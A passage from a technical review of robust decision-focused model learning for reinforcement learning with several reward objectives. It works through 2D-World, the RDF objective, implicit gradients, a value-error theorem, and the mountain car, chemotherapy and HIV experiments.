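Sharma and colleagues designed a small task, which a later version of the preprint calls 2D-World, to show tied models failing. The agent starts at the corner (0, 0) of a plane and can only move right or up. A move right covers 1.5 units and a move up covers 5. The model has a single parameter, the step size θ_c, which it applies in both directions, so no value of θ_c can be correct for both.

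Horizontal position determines the reward on one objective, and in 2D-World there is a bonus for being in a region that extends to 2.5. Height determines the reward on the other. According to the formula in the April 2023 version, the reward at height y is 200 (y/13)² − 1 up to a height of 13, where there is a cliff, and −201 at any greater height. The true steps take the agent to heights of 5, 10 and 15, with rewards of about 29, 117 and −201, so it should climb twice and then move only to the right. Since it cannot move down, a third climb brings the penalty at every later step.

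The training weights are 1 for the horizontal objective and 0 for height. One can find which models tie under these weights by checking, at each position the agent actually reaches, whether the model correctly predicts where the next move will land. The following calculation is not in the paper.

| Move | Where it really lands | Values of θ_c that predict this |
|---|---|---|
| Right from 0 | 1.5, inside the bonus region | up to 2.5 |
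| Right from 1.5 | 3, outside the bonus region | above 1 |
| Up from 0 | 5, below the cliff | up to 13 |
| Up from 5 | 10, below the cliff | up to 8 |
| Up from 10 | 15, over the cliff | above 3 |

For horizontal moves, any step size above 1 and up to 2.5 gives the right answer, so all models with step sizes in that range tie on the training reward. For upward moves, the step size has to be above 3 and at most 8. The two ranges don't overlap, so no single step size works for both objectives.

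A model with θ_c = 1.5 predicts horizontal moves exactly. From a height of 10, it predicts that a climb would end at 11.5, where the reward would be about 156, compared with 117 at the current height. Once height has enough weight, the planner climbs and the agent falls off the cliff. A model with θ_c = 2.5 predicts 12.5, and the agent falls as well. Every model in the tied interval makes this mistake, so choosing better among the exactly tied models would not have prevented it.

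The calculation covers only one move, while a planner looks further ahead and compounds the error in the step size. The reward in the April 2023 version is also more demanding, alternating between 5 and −1 in bands 2.5 units wide along the whole horizontal axis. The returns Sharma and colleagues measured in that version are therefore a useful check on the calculation.

| Model | Step size | Return under the training weights | Average return, horizontal weight 0.75 to 1 | Average return, horizontal weight 0.5 to 1 |
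|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-focused | 1.5 | 51.0 | 5.1 | −11.0 |
| Maximum-likelihood | 3.25 | 50.0 | 125.1 | 224.8 |
| Robust decision-focused | 3.5 | 50.0 | 126.6 | 225.2 |
| True dynamics | 1.5 and 5 | 51.0 | 154.9 | 269.9 |

The decision-focused model matches the true dynamics in training but comes last once height has any weight. Its average is lower over the wider range because the penalty grows with the weight on height. At equal weights, each step beyond the cliff loses about 100 points. The robust decision-focused model, which Sharma and colleagues fitted for a range of weights, ranks first among the three learned models, just ahead of maximum likelihood. Compared with the decision-focused model, both score one point out of 51 lower in training and more than 230 points higher on average over the wider range.

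Sharma and colleagues also compared two decision-focused solutions that both earned 51 in training, so a learner that saw only the training return could not tell them apart. Under another weighting, one earned about 15 and the other about 40.

Maximum likelihood does well here partly through luck. It fits a step size of 3.25, the average of 1.5 and 5, because the data contain equal numbers of horizontal and upward moves. That average happens to be above the threshold of 3. If three quarters of the recorded moves were horizontal, the average would be about 2.4, and the maximum-likelihood agent would go over the cliff too. It avoids the fall only if at least about 43% of the recorded moves are upward.

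The example also depends on height having zero weight in training. With a weight of 0.05, each step beyond the cliff would lower the training return by about 10 points, while the best horizontal reward would contribute less than 5. This would push decision-focused training toward a larger step size. The mountain-car and cancer experiments are a harder test because they check whether such failures occur even when both objectives have positive weight in training.

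### MuZero as a test on a larger scale

Large systems learn models of the same general type as the one-parameter model. Grimm and colleagues interpret five earlier algorithms as forms of value equivalence. Of the five, they credit only MuZero with both many policies and many functions, which they suggest may explain its stronger performance. In the 2021 paper, they show that, under mild assumptions, the loss MuZero minimises is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. A change to MuZero based on this result brought a small but significant improvement on Atari games.

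Minimising a bound doesn't guarantee that the learned model is equivalent to the real environment for policies outside the training data. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurately trained MuZero models predicted the value of various policies. The models did poorly on policies unlike those that had generated the data, which limited how far planning could improve on what the agent already did. MuZero's search partly compensates for this with a learned *policy prior*, a first guess at which actions are good. The prior directs the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

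He and colleagues varied the policies but not the reward, so their study doesn't measure what happens when the weights change. It is still relevant because new weights often make a different policy optimal, and the agent may have seldom followed that policy in training. The prior would then hinder planning, since it favours actions that were good under the old weights. A direct test would give the trained model a new reward and let the agent plan again. In MuZero, that takes more than changing a few numbers, because the model predicts the total reward rather than a separate reward for each objective.

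### Underspecification and Rashomon sets

Such ties also occur in prediction tasks that involve no planning. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They retrained models with changes as slight as a new random seed. The resulting models had nearly the same test scores but differed in how well they performed on inputs such as corrupted photographs or eye scans from a type of camera not in the training data.

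One of their illustrations is a simple epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate and the length of time a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, little more than the growth rate can be estimated from case numbers. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with 5 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.5 − 1/5 = 0.3, and a transmission rate of 0.4 with 10 infectious days gives 0.4 − 1/10 = 0.3. (These numbers are chosen here for illustration.) The two versions fit the early data equally well, but at the peak the first has about 23% of the population infected at once and the second about 40%.

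D'Amour and colleagues studied changes in the data that a model receives. These can be hard to prepare for, since a hospital, for example, cannot collect scans from a camera that has not been built yet. A change of reward weights is easier to prepare for because the environment stays the same. A learner with a simulator can plan for any weighting in the expected range and measure the true return before deployment.

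Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, called this the *Rashomon effect*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A *Rashomon set* contains every model whose score is within a chosen tolerance of the best.

In the April 2023 task, the set of qualifying models depends heavily on the tolerance. With no tolerance, only models that earn the full 51 points in training qualify, which excludes the step sizes of 3.25 and 3.5. A tolerance of one point admits both, and they earn much better returns under other weights. Sharma and colleagues leave open how the size of this set generally relates to the range of weights that its best model can handle.

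## Fitting a model to a range of reward weights

A model that scores slightly lower in training can do much better under other weights. To limit how much training return is given up for this gain, the robust decision-focused (RDF) method of Sharma and colleagues sets a minimum for the true return under the training weights. Among the models that meet it, the method searches for the one with the highest average true return over the weights expected at deployment.

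### An average with a floor

In symbols, the method solves

θ_RDF = argmax over θ of E_w [ J_w(θ) ] subject to J_w̄(θ) ≥ δ

E_w is the average over the distribution of deployment weights, and δ is the floor. If there are two objectives and all weights in the range are equally likely, maximising the average means maximising the area under the curve of true return against w.

The third version of the preprint has "arg min" in front of the average return. This must be a misprint, since minimising the return would select the worst model. The second version minimises a different objective, the Bellman error, which measures how far a policy's action values are from satisfying the Bellman optimality equation in the real environment. Lower is better for this objective, because an optimal policy has a Bellman error of zero.

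Setting δ requires first training an ordinary decision-focused model. In the second version's dosing experiment, Sharma and colleagues set the floor at 0.95, 0.98 or 1 times that model's training return. They tried nothing lower because training without a floor already reached 0.95 times that return. If the decision-focused model has the highest possible training return, a floor of 1 lets the learner choose only among models that tie with it. That would not help in 2D-World, where every tied model sends the agent over the cliff.

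Constrained problems are awkward to optimise, so Sharma and colleagues turn the floor into a term of the objective:

maximise E_w [ J_w(θ) ] + λ J_w̄(θ)

The multiplier λ sets how much training return counts relative to average return. When λ = 0, the training reward affects learning only if the training weights lie in the deployment range. As λ grows without limit, the first term stops mattering and the method becomes decision-focused training.

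What counts as a "very large" λ depends on the task. In the April 2023 version of 2D-World, the decision-focused model beat the RDF model by one point in training but fell behind it by about 236 points on average over the wider range, so it has the higher combined score only when λ exceeds about 236. A floor is easier to discuss with a clinician than a value of λ, because the floor is a return.

Sharma and colleagues describe two ways to find λ. One adjusts λ during training, depending on whether the model meets the floor. The other trains a model for each of several fixed values of λ and checks each model's training return. Fixed values can miss good compromises. Suppose three models have training and average returns of (10, 0), (8, 3) and (5, 10). With a floor of 8 on training return, the second model is the best choice, but no fixed λ selects it, because the third model scores highest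 when λ is below 2 and the first when λ is above 2.

### One update of the model

The algorithm starts with a grid of weightings spread over the deployment range and some initial parameters θ. It then repeats four steps:

1. Plan with the current model T_θ for the training weights and for each weighting on the grid.
2. Measure how well each plan does in the real environment under its own weights, using the simulator.
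3. Average the results over the grid and add λ times the result for the training weights.
4. Calculate how a small change in θ would affect this total, and adjust θ accordingly.

All the plans come from the same θ, so the objectives can conflict in the fourth step. One weighting may work better with a longer step size and another with a shorter one, and the update follows the sum of the changes that each weighting would make on its own.

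In the second version of the paper, step 2 of the algorithm computes the error with the learned model instead of the real dynamics. A learner that followed this step literally would learn nothing, because a plan is always optimal in the model that produced it. The paper's objective and gradient formula both use the real dynamics.

A model with a single parameter can be fitted without even a gradient. In the second version's 2D-World, Sharma and colleagues tried 50 step sizes between 0 and 6 and calculated the return of the best plan for each.

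The grid takes little compute when there are two objectives, because the weights lie on a line and a spacing of 0.1 gives only 11 points. With four objectives, the same spacing gives 286. For their four-objective HIV treatment task, Sharma and colleagues used 12 weightings plus the training weights. Four of the 12 put 0.7 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the others, and the remaining eight are closer to equal weights. A grid this coarse can miss weights for which the plan performs badly, because the true return of a plan made with a misspecified model can drop suddenly between two grid points.

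### A gradient through the planner

Joseph and colleagues improved a model's return by changing one parameter at a time and replanning after each change. This is slow when the model has many parameters, and slower still when each change requires a new plan for every reward weighting. A gradient gives the effect of all the parameters at once, but computing it requires differentiating through the planner, which is a search procedure rather than a formula.

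RDF takes its solution from the gradient method of Nikishin and colleagues. The first step is to make the planner smooth. An ordinary planner takes the action with the highest value, so a small change in the model usually changes nothing, and then at some point the choice flips. The return is flat on either side of the flip and jumps in between, which leaves a gradient method with nothing to follow. Nikishin and colleagues replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with a soft version:

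max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) → α log Σ_a′ exp( Q(s′, a′) / α )

The agent then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α). As the *temperature* α approaches zero, the soft planner becomes the ordinary one.

At w = 0.4, the model with the error about treatment D predicts 0.60 for D and 0.56 for B, the better treatment. With α = 0.01, the soft planner gives D a probability of about 98% and B about 2%. Slightly lowering the estimate for D moves some probability to B and raises the true return, so the gradient points towards correcting the error. At the training weight of 0.75, the model predicts 0.43 for D and 0.65 for A. The probability of D is then about 2 in ten billion, and the gradient is practically zero. Training only at w = 0.75 would therefore leave the error in place, but including w = 0.4 provides a gradient for correcting it.

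The second step finds out how the planner's solution moves when the model changes. Let x stand for the numbers that describe the solution, such as the action values, and let ℓ(x, θ) be the loss that the planner minimises in the learned model. At the solution, the slope of ℓ in x is zero. If θ changes a little, x has to move so that the slope stays at zero, which gives

(∂²ℓ/∂x²) dx + (∂²ℓ/∂x∂θ) dθ = 0

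and therefore

dx/dθ = − [ ∂²ℓ/∂x² ]⁻¹ ∂²ℓ/∂x∂θ

This is the *implicit gradient*. Multiplying it by the effect of x on the true return gives the effect of θ on that return:

dJ/dθ = (∂J/∂x) · (dx/dθ)

The calculation uses only the finished plan, not the steps that produced it, so it works with any planner whose solution varies smoothly with θ. RDF repeats the calculation for every weighting and adds the results, multiplying the result for the training weights by λ.

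Nikishin and colleagues tested the gradient with a single reward on CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole. They shrank the hidden layers of the model's networks to one unit each. One such model still produced a policy with the maximum return of 500, even though decision-focused models in general predicted the next state less accurately than an untrained network. This model predicted an almost constant cart velocity and unrealistic cart positions. Nikishin and colleagues suggest that a model that leaves out irrelevant parts of the state might transfer directly to new tasks with the same dynamics. That could work if the same parts are irrelevant to the new task. But if the new reward penalised a fast-moving cart, this model could not be used to plan for it.

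### The inverse matrix

The term in square brackets in the implicit gradient is a matrix with a row and a column for each number in x. For a neural network with 10,000 weights, the matrix has 100 million entries, and the formula uses its inverse. Nikishin and colleagues replaced the inverse with the identity matrix, which amounts to leaving it out. They were surprised to find that this did no noticeable harm, either in a problem with two states or on CartPole. They conjecture that the inverse helps only close to an exact solution of the planning problem, which their fast planner never reaches. With neural networks, the matrix also may not have a usable inverse.

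In the HIV task, however, Sharma and colleagues found that neither decision-focused nor RDF training worked until they estimated the inverse reasonably well. To do this, they used ten iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which solves the necessary equations without writing out the matrix. They suspect that the task's complexity is the reason, but leave open when a crude approximation is good enough.

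A small invented example shows how leaving out the inverse can fail. Suppose the planner's solution consists of two numbers, x and y, with

ℓ = ½x² − θx + 50y² − θy

The solution is x = θ and y = θ/100, so raising θ by 1 raises x by 1 and y by only 0.01. If the true return gains 1 for each unit of x and loses 2 for each unit of y, its gradient with respect to θ is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, and the learner should increase θ. With the identity matrix, x and y both appear to rise by 1, so the computed gradient is 1 − 2 = −1 and the learner decreases θ instead.

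When gradients from several reward weightings are summed, an error like this also changes how much each weighting influences the shared model. If the omitted inverse would have scaled one plan's gradient down and another's up, the first plan's weighting has too much influence. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether this contributed to the failure, and decision-focused training, which uses only one weighting, also failed.

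### What the planning costs

Each update of θ needs a plan for every weighting, so the planner's speed largely determines whether the method is practical. In the dosing problem, planning took under a second with the linear quadratic regulator and an hour or more with a deep Q-network. At an hour per plan, a single update with the HIV task's 13 weightings would take more than half a day if each plan started from scratch.

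Deep networks become practical if the learner doesn't have to finish planning before each model update. Nikishin and colleagues update the action-value network a few times, update the model once, and continue from the same network. On CartPole, one network update per model update worked about as well as three or ten. Sharma and colleagues do the same in the HIV task and also share one network across the weightings. It has one hidden layer of 1,024 units and 13 outputs, one for each weighting. This is eight times as wide as the 128-unit network they used to train the decision-focused policy, but it replaces 13 separate networks.

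Sharing makes training less stable because returns can be much larger under some weightings than others, so the largest errors dominate the updates. Sharma and colleagues report that rescaling the losses was crucial. If the grid changes during training, the learner can add or replace an output without starting over.

At deployment the agent plans only once, for the weights it receives. This planning is faster because the model is simple, so a decision-focused or maximum-likelihood model from the same class would be equally fast.

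### Theorem 1

The limits that Sharma and colleagues prove for errors in planned action values come from a theorem that compares RDF with decision-focused training. Let Q*_w be the optimal action values in the real environment and Q̂_w the values that a planner computes in a learned model. B_w is the planning update with the real dynamics, and B̂_w is the same update with the model. The model's one-step error is

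ε_w = max over (s, a) of | B_w Q̂_w − B̂_w Q̂_w |

The theorem assumes that the rewards are known and lie between 0 and r_max. It then gives these limits on the largest difference between Q*_w and Q̂_w:

| Model | Weights | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| RDF | any w in the deployment range | ε_w / (1 − γ) |
| Decision-focused | training weights | ε_w̄ / (1 − γ) |
| Decision-focused | any other weights | γ r_max / (1 − γ)² |

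The proof of the first two limits is short. Each set of values stays the same under its own update, so Q*_w = B_w Q*_w and Q̂_w = B̂_w Q̂_w. Therefore

| Q*_w − Q̂_w | ≤ | B_w Q*_w − B_w Q̂_w | + | B_w Q̂_w − B̂_w Q̂_w |

The second term on the right is at most ε_w. In the first term, both sides use the real dynamics and the same reward, so they differ only in their discounted next values, and the term is at most γD, where D is the largest gap. Therefore D ≤ γD + ε_w, which gives D ≤ ε_w / (1 − γ).

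The third limit uses the same argument but replaces ε_w with the worst error any model could make. The model's probabilities can differ from the true ones by at most 2 in total, which happens when the model gives all its probability to outcomes that cannot occur. No value is further than r_max / (2(1 − γ)) from the middle of the possible range. Multiplying these two bounds together and then by γ gives γ r_max / (1 − γ), and dividing by 1 − γ gives the limit in the table. Nikishin and colleagues had derived the same expression for a maximum-likelihood model, with the model's actual probability error in place of the 2.

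Sharma and colleagues' comparison of these limits is much weaker than it looks. They conclude that RDF has the tighter bound away from the training weights, because RDF training reduces ε_w there while the decision-focused limit is a constant.

### Testing the comparison

At γ = 0.9, the decision-focused limit is 90 r_max. But every return is between 0 and 10 r_max, so two value functions can't differ by more than 10 r_max. The true and predicted values also share the known first reward, which lowers the maximum difference to 9 r_max. In general, the maximum difference is γ r_max / (1 − γ). The theorem's limit is 1 / (1 − γ) times as large, so for every positive discount factor, the limit is larger than any model's error can be.

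*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) explains where the excess comes from. The *simulation lemma* is the standard limit on how far a policy's value in a model can differ from its value in the real environment. Its usual proof counts the same share of probability as newly misplaced at every step, so after enough steps the total exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and predicted distributions over states overlap. This overlap shrinks at each step but never falls below zero.

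For known rewards and γ = 0.9, their formula and the usual one give the following limits, in multiples of r_max:

| Probability misplaced at each step | Usual limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 9 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 45 | 8.2 |
| 100% | 90 | 9 |

The two agree closely for small errors. At an error of 100%, which Theorem 1 assumes for the decision-focused model, they differ by a factor of ten. Lobel and Parr also use a two-state example to prove that their limit cannot be improved. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, while in the model it sometimes moves to a state with no reward and never leaves. The value error then equals their limit.

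Even with a tighter formula, the comparison would be unequal, because the theorem compares the RDF model's actual error with the worst possible error for the decision-focused model. The proof of the RDF limit doesn't depend on RDF training, so the limit holds for any model with its own ε_w, including a decision-focused model under weights it wasn't trained on. The worst-case limit also holds for an RDF model.

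In the three-state example, the wrong model predicts an average next value of 4 at w = 0.4 instead of the true 5. With γ = 0.9, its action value is therefore off by 0.9. Its own one-step error is also 0.9, which gives a limit of 9. Since rewards go up to 10, the theorem's limit for a decision-focused model is 900.

A fair comparison would need to show that RDF training leads to a smaller ε_w than decision-focused training at the weights in question. This is plausible on average, since lowering the Bellman error over the range tends to lower ε_w. It doesn't follow for each w, because a misspecified model may improve at some weights by getting worse at others. The third version's objective is even less closely related to ε_w, because it maximises return rather than the accuracy of the values.

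The theorem also applies to the values the planner computes, not to the true return of the resulting policy. If a model overrates every action by the same amount, the values are wrong but the policy is optimal. However, a small error in the values can also lead to a larger loss in return. If every computed value is within e of the true value, the planner may choose an action up to 2e worse than the best. It may do so at every step, for a total loss of up to 2e / (1 − γ), or 20e at γ = 0.9. Lobel and Parr give a smaller limit, twice the value error, but it holds only if the model predicts the value of every policy to within that error, and Theorem 1 limits only the error in the optimal values.

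If a model has a small one-step error under a given set of weights, the theorem guarantees that its action values under those weights are accurate, however the model was trained. The theorem does not prove that RDF training makes this error small.

### The 20-state check

Sharma and colleagues also compared the limits numerically in an artificial environment with 20 states, two actions and γ = 0.9. They chose the transition probabilities randomly and made the last state a dead end without reward. Each of the two reward functions was zero for about 60% of the state-action pairs and between 0 and 40 for the rest. The training weight was 0.2, and the deployment weights were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

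For deployment weights above 0.8, the limit on the RDF model's value error was lower than the decision-focused model's actual value error. The RDF model's error cannot exceed its limit, so the RDF model must have been more accurate at those weights. This result is stronger than the theorem because it uses the decision-focused model's actual error. Between 0.2 and 0.8, the RDF model may still have been more accurate, but the limit does not guarantee it.

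The check uses one random environment with one seed, so it shows that the advantage can occur but not how often. The accompanying code generates the environment but not the learned models, which makes it hard to judge how severely the model class was restricted. The environment is also easy for a planner. Either action can lead to any other state, so the choice between them probably depends a good deal on the immediate reward, which the agent knows. As in the theorem, the error is in the action values, so the check doesn't show whether RDF models earn higher returns. The simulator experiments test that.

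### What the method assumes

RDF relies on unlimited access to the simulator during training. Sharma and colleagues justify the later switch to a simple model by noting that faithful simulators can be expensive or hard to access. One of their examples is an organ-on-a-chip, a device with living cells that imitates part of a lung. But the expense is also a problem during training. With 13 weightings, 1,000 updates and ten runs to estimate each return, the learner would need 130,000 runs, which is easy with a set of differential equations but infeasible with living cells.

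Unlimited access to the simulator also strengthens the case for training a set of policies in advance, because policies trained directly in the simulator carry no errors from a simplified model. Sharma and colleagues leave out such multi-objective methods because they want a simple transition model that people can inspect and use for further planning. This is a good reason if a hospital needs to understand the predicted course of a disease. If only the treatment decisions matter, stored policies are the more obvious choice, and using RDF instead would require evidence that it does better.

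All the objectives must be known before training, and someone has to supply the range of weights. Sharma and colleagues argue that experts can often name the trade-offs common in their field, even when they can't say how likely each one is. They therefore treat all weights in the range as equally likely. If better information is available, the learner can give some grid points more influence. Outside the range, the method's only protection is the floor at the training weights.

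The effect of averaging uniformly over w depends on the scale of each reward. Suppose tumour reduction has weight w, the drug penalty has weight 1 − w, and w runs from 0.5 to 1. One unit of penalty then counts as much as between 0 and 1 units of tumour reduction. If the hospital records the drug concentration in units a tenth as large, every penalty becomes ten times as big, and over the same range of w, one old unit of penalty counts as much as between 0 and 10 units of tumour reduction. An expert who chooses the range therefore has to know the scale of each reward.

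The average also mostly reflects the weightings with high returns, so a failure at the others barely lowers it. In 2D-World, for example, a good plan earns about 50 points when only horizontal position counts and several hundred when height counts equally. For their evaluation, Sharma and colleagues rescale the returns under each weighting to run from 0 to 1 so that no single weighting dominates. The training objective as written does not include this rescaling, so anyone applying it has to decide whether a lost point should count equally under every weighting.

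## What the experiments measured

Besides 2D-World, Sharma and colleagues ran four larger tests: a car that has to climb out of a valley, chemotherapy dosing, HIV treatment, and the care of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. The second and third versions of the preprint both include the dosing test. The second also has the car and HIV tests, which the third replaces with the test on intensive-care records. In the three simulator tests, every objective had some weight in training, so the decision-focused model could not leave any of them out without performing worse in training, whereas in 2D-World it could leave out height.

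### How the models were compared

Each test compares a maximum-likelihood model, a decision-focused model and an RDF model from the same restricted class. Sharma and colleagues train each model once and then plan with it for every deployment weighting. They also use an oracle, which is a decision-focused model refitted for each deployment weighting with access to the real dynamics. The oracle shows how well the model class can perform when its parameters can differ for each weighting, so its lead over the RDF model is the performance lost by using one model for all of them. That lead doesn't include the performance lost by restricting the class, which Joseph and colleagues called representational bias.

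The experiments measured the true return under the training weights and the average true return over the deployment range. In the simulators, Sharma and colleagues rescale the returns under each weighting so that the lowest observed return is 0 and the highest is 1. They report means and standard errors over ten random seeds.

This rescaling hides how large the differences between models are. Three models that earn 100, 101 and 102 points under some weighting score 0, 0.5 and 1, and so do three models that earn 0, 50 and 100. The ten seeds repeat the training in the same environment, so a small standard error shows only that the result is repeatable in that environment. Most results appear as plots without printed values, so readers can often see the direction of an effect but only roughly estimate its size.

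Sharma and colleagues say they left existing model-based methods for multiple objectives out of the comparison because those methods plan once and then only evaluate the plan under other weights, and because they fit their models by maximum likelihood or Bayesian inference. The baselines also don't include an agent that keeps its training policy, which matters in the first test.

### Mountain car

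This experiment uses the standard problem that Joseph and colleagues had adapted, and adds fuel as a second objective. At each step the car can accelerate forwards, accelerate backwards or coast, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Each step subtracts 1 point from the time objective, and each acceleration subtracts 0.1 points from the fuel objective. The car's position and velocity are continuous, but the learned model is a table that divides each of them into 15 bins. It treats all positions and velocities within each of the resulting 225 cells as the same state. The weight on time is 0.95 in training and ranges from 0.75 to 1 in deployment.

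Two decision-focused solutions that did equally well in training, at a weight of 0.95, had very different returns at 0.94, where one still earned a high return and the other a very poor one. Two fixed policies that tie at 0.95 can differ by at most about 0.2 points at 0.94, because total fuel costs never exceed 20 points. Replanning therefore probably caused the gap. The small change in the weights would have led the planner to a different plan that looked slightly better in the table but was much worse on the real hill.

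When the reward gave fuel more weight, the decision-focused models saved fuel but never reached the goal. The RDF models reached the goal sooner than either of the others and kept acceleration low, and they lost almost no performance under the training weights. Maximum likelihood transferred better than decision-focused training but not as well as RDF.

Staying in the valley is a bad plan anywhere in this range. Even at 0.75, each step loses 0.75 points, and accelerating loses only 0.025 more. A plausible explanation is that errors in the table made the goal look nearly unreachable, so fuel use seemed to be the only penalty the car could still avoid.

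Keeping the old policy would have prevented the failure. At the training weights, one time step is penalized as much as 190 accelerations, so the best policy is the fastest one. Suppose it takes 120 steps and accelerates on all of them. At a time weight of 0.75, it loses 90 points for time and 3 for fuel, and no other policy can beat it by more than those 3 points. A car that stays in the valley loses 150. The test is good evidence that planning again with a decision-focused model can fail badly after a tiny change of weights, but it provides little evidence that anyone needs RDF for this problem, since an agent with a fast training policy could have ignored the new weights while losing almost nothing.

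### Chemotherapy dosing

The conflict is more serious in the dosing problem, because the drug that shrinks the tumour also causes the side effects. The April 2023 version of the preprint reports the returns before rescaling, with standard deviations, for two choices of training weight.

| Model | Return at training weight 0.75 | Average over 0.5 to 1 | Return at training weight 0.25 | Average over 0 to 0.5 |
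|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-focused | 12.4 ± 0.2 | 8.0 ± 0.9 | −6.4 ± 1.0 | −6.9 ± 0.9 |
| Maximum-likelihood | −12.2 ± 0.6 | −11.7 ± 0.2 | −55.4 ± 0.2 | −50.6 ± 0.1 |
| RDF | 11.0 ± 0.2 | 10.1 ± 0.3 | −5.4 ± 0.7 | −5.2 ± 0.7 |

With a training weight of 0.75, the RDF model loses 1.4 points in training but gains 2.1 on average, a far smaller benefit than in 2D-World. Maximum likelihood, which did well in 2D-World, fails here under both training weights.

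Rescaling the returns can make a loss look smaller. At 0.75, the RDF model's training return is 11% lower than the decision-focused model's. If the three training returns are scaled from 0 to 1, the RDF model scores 0.94 and the loss looks like 6%, because the failed maximum-likelihood model's return becomes 0.

With a training weight of 0.25, the RDF model has a higher mean return than the decision-focused model even in training. If both methods reached their optimum, the decision-focused model's return would be at least as high, since it is by definition the best in its class under the training weights. The difference is about as large as the spread between runs, so it may be due to chance. If it is not, decision-focused training did not reach its optimum, and part of RDF's advantage comes from the extra gradients from the other weightings.

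For the training weight of 0.75, the third version prints how much each schedule reduced the tumour's diameter at 21 weights, spaced 0.025 apart and rounded to two decimals. Some of them are:

| Weight on tumour reduction | Decision-focused model | RDF model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 54.5% | 52.4% |
| 0.75 (training) | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| 0.70 | 38.6% | 50.0% |
| 0.68 | 14.6% | 48.9% |
| 0.60 | 19.8% | 46.9% |
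| 0.50 | 18.6% | 39.8% |

A companion plot of drug levels uses the same label for the RDF model but shows smaller reductions for it, such as 46.6% at a weight of 0.75, 44.2% at 0.68 and 32.7% at 0.50. The two plots may come from different runs. In both, the RDF model's reductions stay far above the decision-focused model's once the weight falls below 0.70.

Some of the fall is intended. A lower weight on the tumour means a higher weight on side effects, so a good planner gives less of the drug and leaves a larger tumour. The change may be abrupt, because each dose is all or nothing. But apart from small effects of discounting, a planner with a correct model would not shrink the tumour less when the weight on shrinking it goes up. The decision-focused model's tumour reduction drops from 19.8% to 14.6% as the weight rises from 0.60 to 0.68, and the RDF model's also dips in places, by about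 one percentage point.

It is fairer to compare schedules with the same number of doses. Under the maximum-likelihood equation for the drug level, each dose adds 0.76 / (1 − 0.76), or about 3.2 units, to the concentration summed over all steps. The timing of the dose doesn't change this amount, except near the end of treatment. Two schedules with the same number of doses therefore carry nearly the same penalty, so the one that shrinks the tumour more is better under any weighting that includes the tumour.

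For patients limited to four to six doses, for whom side effects matter most, Sharma and colleagues report a reduction of about 35% with RDF and 20% with the decision-focused model. Both methods give a similar number of doses, so the difference must come from when the doses are given. For patients who tolerate more doses, both methods reach about 50%.

The test also produced several decision-focused solutions with very different average returns. Some RDF models matched the decision-focused models' training return but had a higher average return. Choosing better among models with similar training returns therefore helps here, unlike in 2D-World, where no model that tied in training could avoid the cliff.

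The average is also a poor guide to the reduction at most individual weights. The decision-focused model's mean reduction over the 21 weights is about 39%, but the reduction is above 50% at eleven weights, below 20% at eight, and near the mean at only two. A patient with one of those eight weightings doesn't benefit from the good results at the other end of the range.

### What the dosing models predict

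The linear models are small enough to compare number by number. The first four rows give the typical error (root mean square) in predicting the next state, and the remaining rows describe the equation for the next drug concentration.

| | Maximum-likelihood | Decision-focused | RDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, drug concentration | 0.14 | 3.94 | 1.70 |
| Error, proliferative tissue | 0.87 | 3.48 | 2.36 |
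| Error, quiescent tissue | 6.80 | 7.53 | 7.41 |
| Error, damaged tissue | 5.19 | 5.92 | 5.30 |
| Share of the drug that remains after a step | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Amount added by a dose | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Amount added per time step elapsed | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.13 |

The RDF model predicts all four quantities better than the decision-focused model and worse than the maximum-likelihood model. That order makes sense because fewer prediction errors are harmless when a model has to work for more reward weightings. Much of the lost accuracy is in the drug concentration, which a linear model can predict almost perfectly.

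The errors there are so large that both return-based models predict the drug level worse than a constant would. Under continuous dosing the concentration levels off at about 3.2 units, so a model that always predicted 1.6 would never be off by more than about 1.6. At time step 20, with a current concentration of 1 and a new dose, the maximum-likelihood equation predicts a concentration of 1.5. Without their tissue terms, the RDF equation predicts 4.1 and the decision-focused equation predicts −0.8, which is impossible because a concentration can't be negative.

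Sharma and colleagues attribute the dosing results to opposite errors in the two models. The RDF model overestimates the drug concentration when there is already a lot of drug in the body or when treatment is far along. If high concentrations are penalised, its planner then holds back the drug, which is what a patient with a low weight on tumour reduction needs. The decision-focused model underestimates the concentration, so its planner doses more aggressively.

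The explanation is only partly convincing. With a linear model and a linear reward, the time term adds the same amount to the predicted concentration whether or not the patient gets a dose, so it cannot affect the choice, but the other two coefficients can. Over all later steps, one dose adds a total of 0.60 / (1 − 0.64), or about 1.7 units, in the decision-focused model, compared with 4.1 in the RDF model and 3.2 in the accurate equation. Planning with the decision-focused model therefore underestimates the side effects of a dose by about half, while planning with the RDF model overestimates them by about a quarter.

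At low weights, the decision-focused schedules shrink the tumour by only 15% to 20%, about what that model achieves with four to six doses. An agent that underestimates side effects should instead give too much of the drug and shrink the tumour more, so errors in the tissue equations must also play a part, perhaps because the equations mispredict when a dose does the most good. The coefficients for the drug level are easy to read, but they do not explain the schedule by themselves.

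### HIV treatment

The HIV simulator has four objectives. Its state consists of six numbers: healthy and infected CD4 T-cells, healthy and infected macrophages, the viral load, and the cytotoxic T-cells that kill infected cells. Every five days the agent gives a reverse transcriptase inhibitor, a protease inhibitor, both or neither. The aim is a viral load below 40 copies per millilitre.

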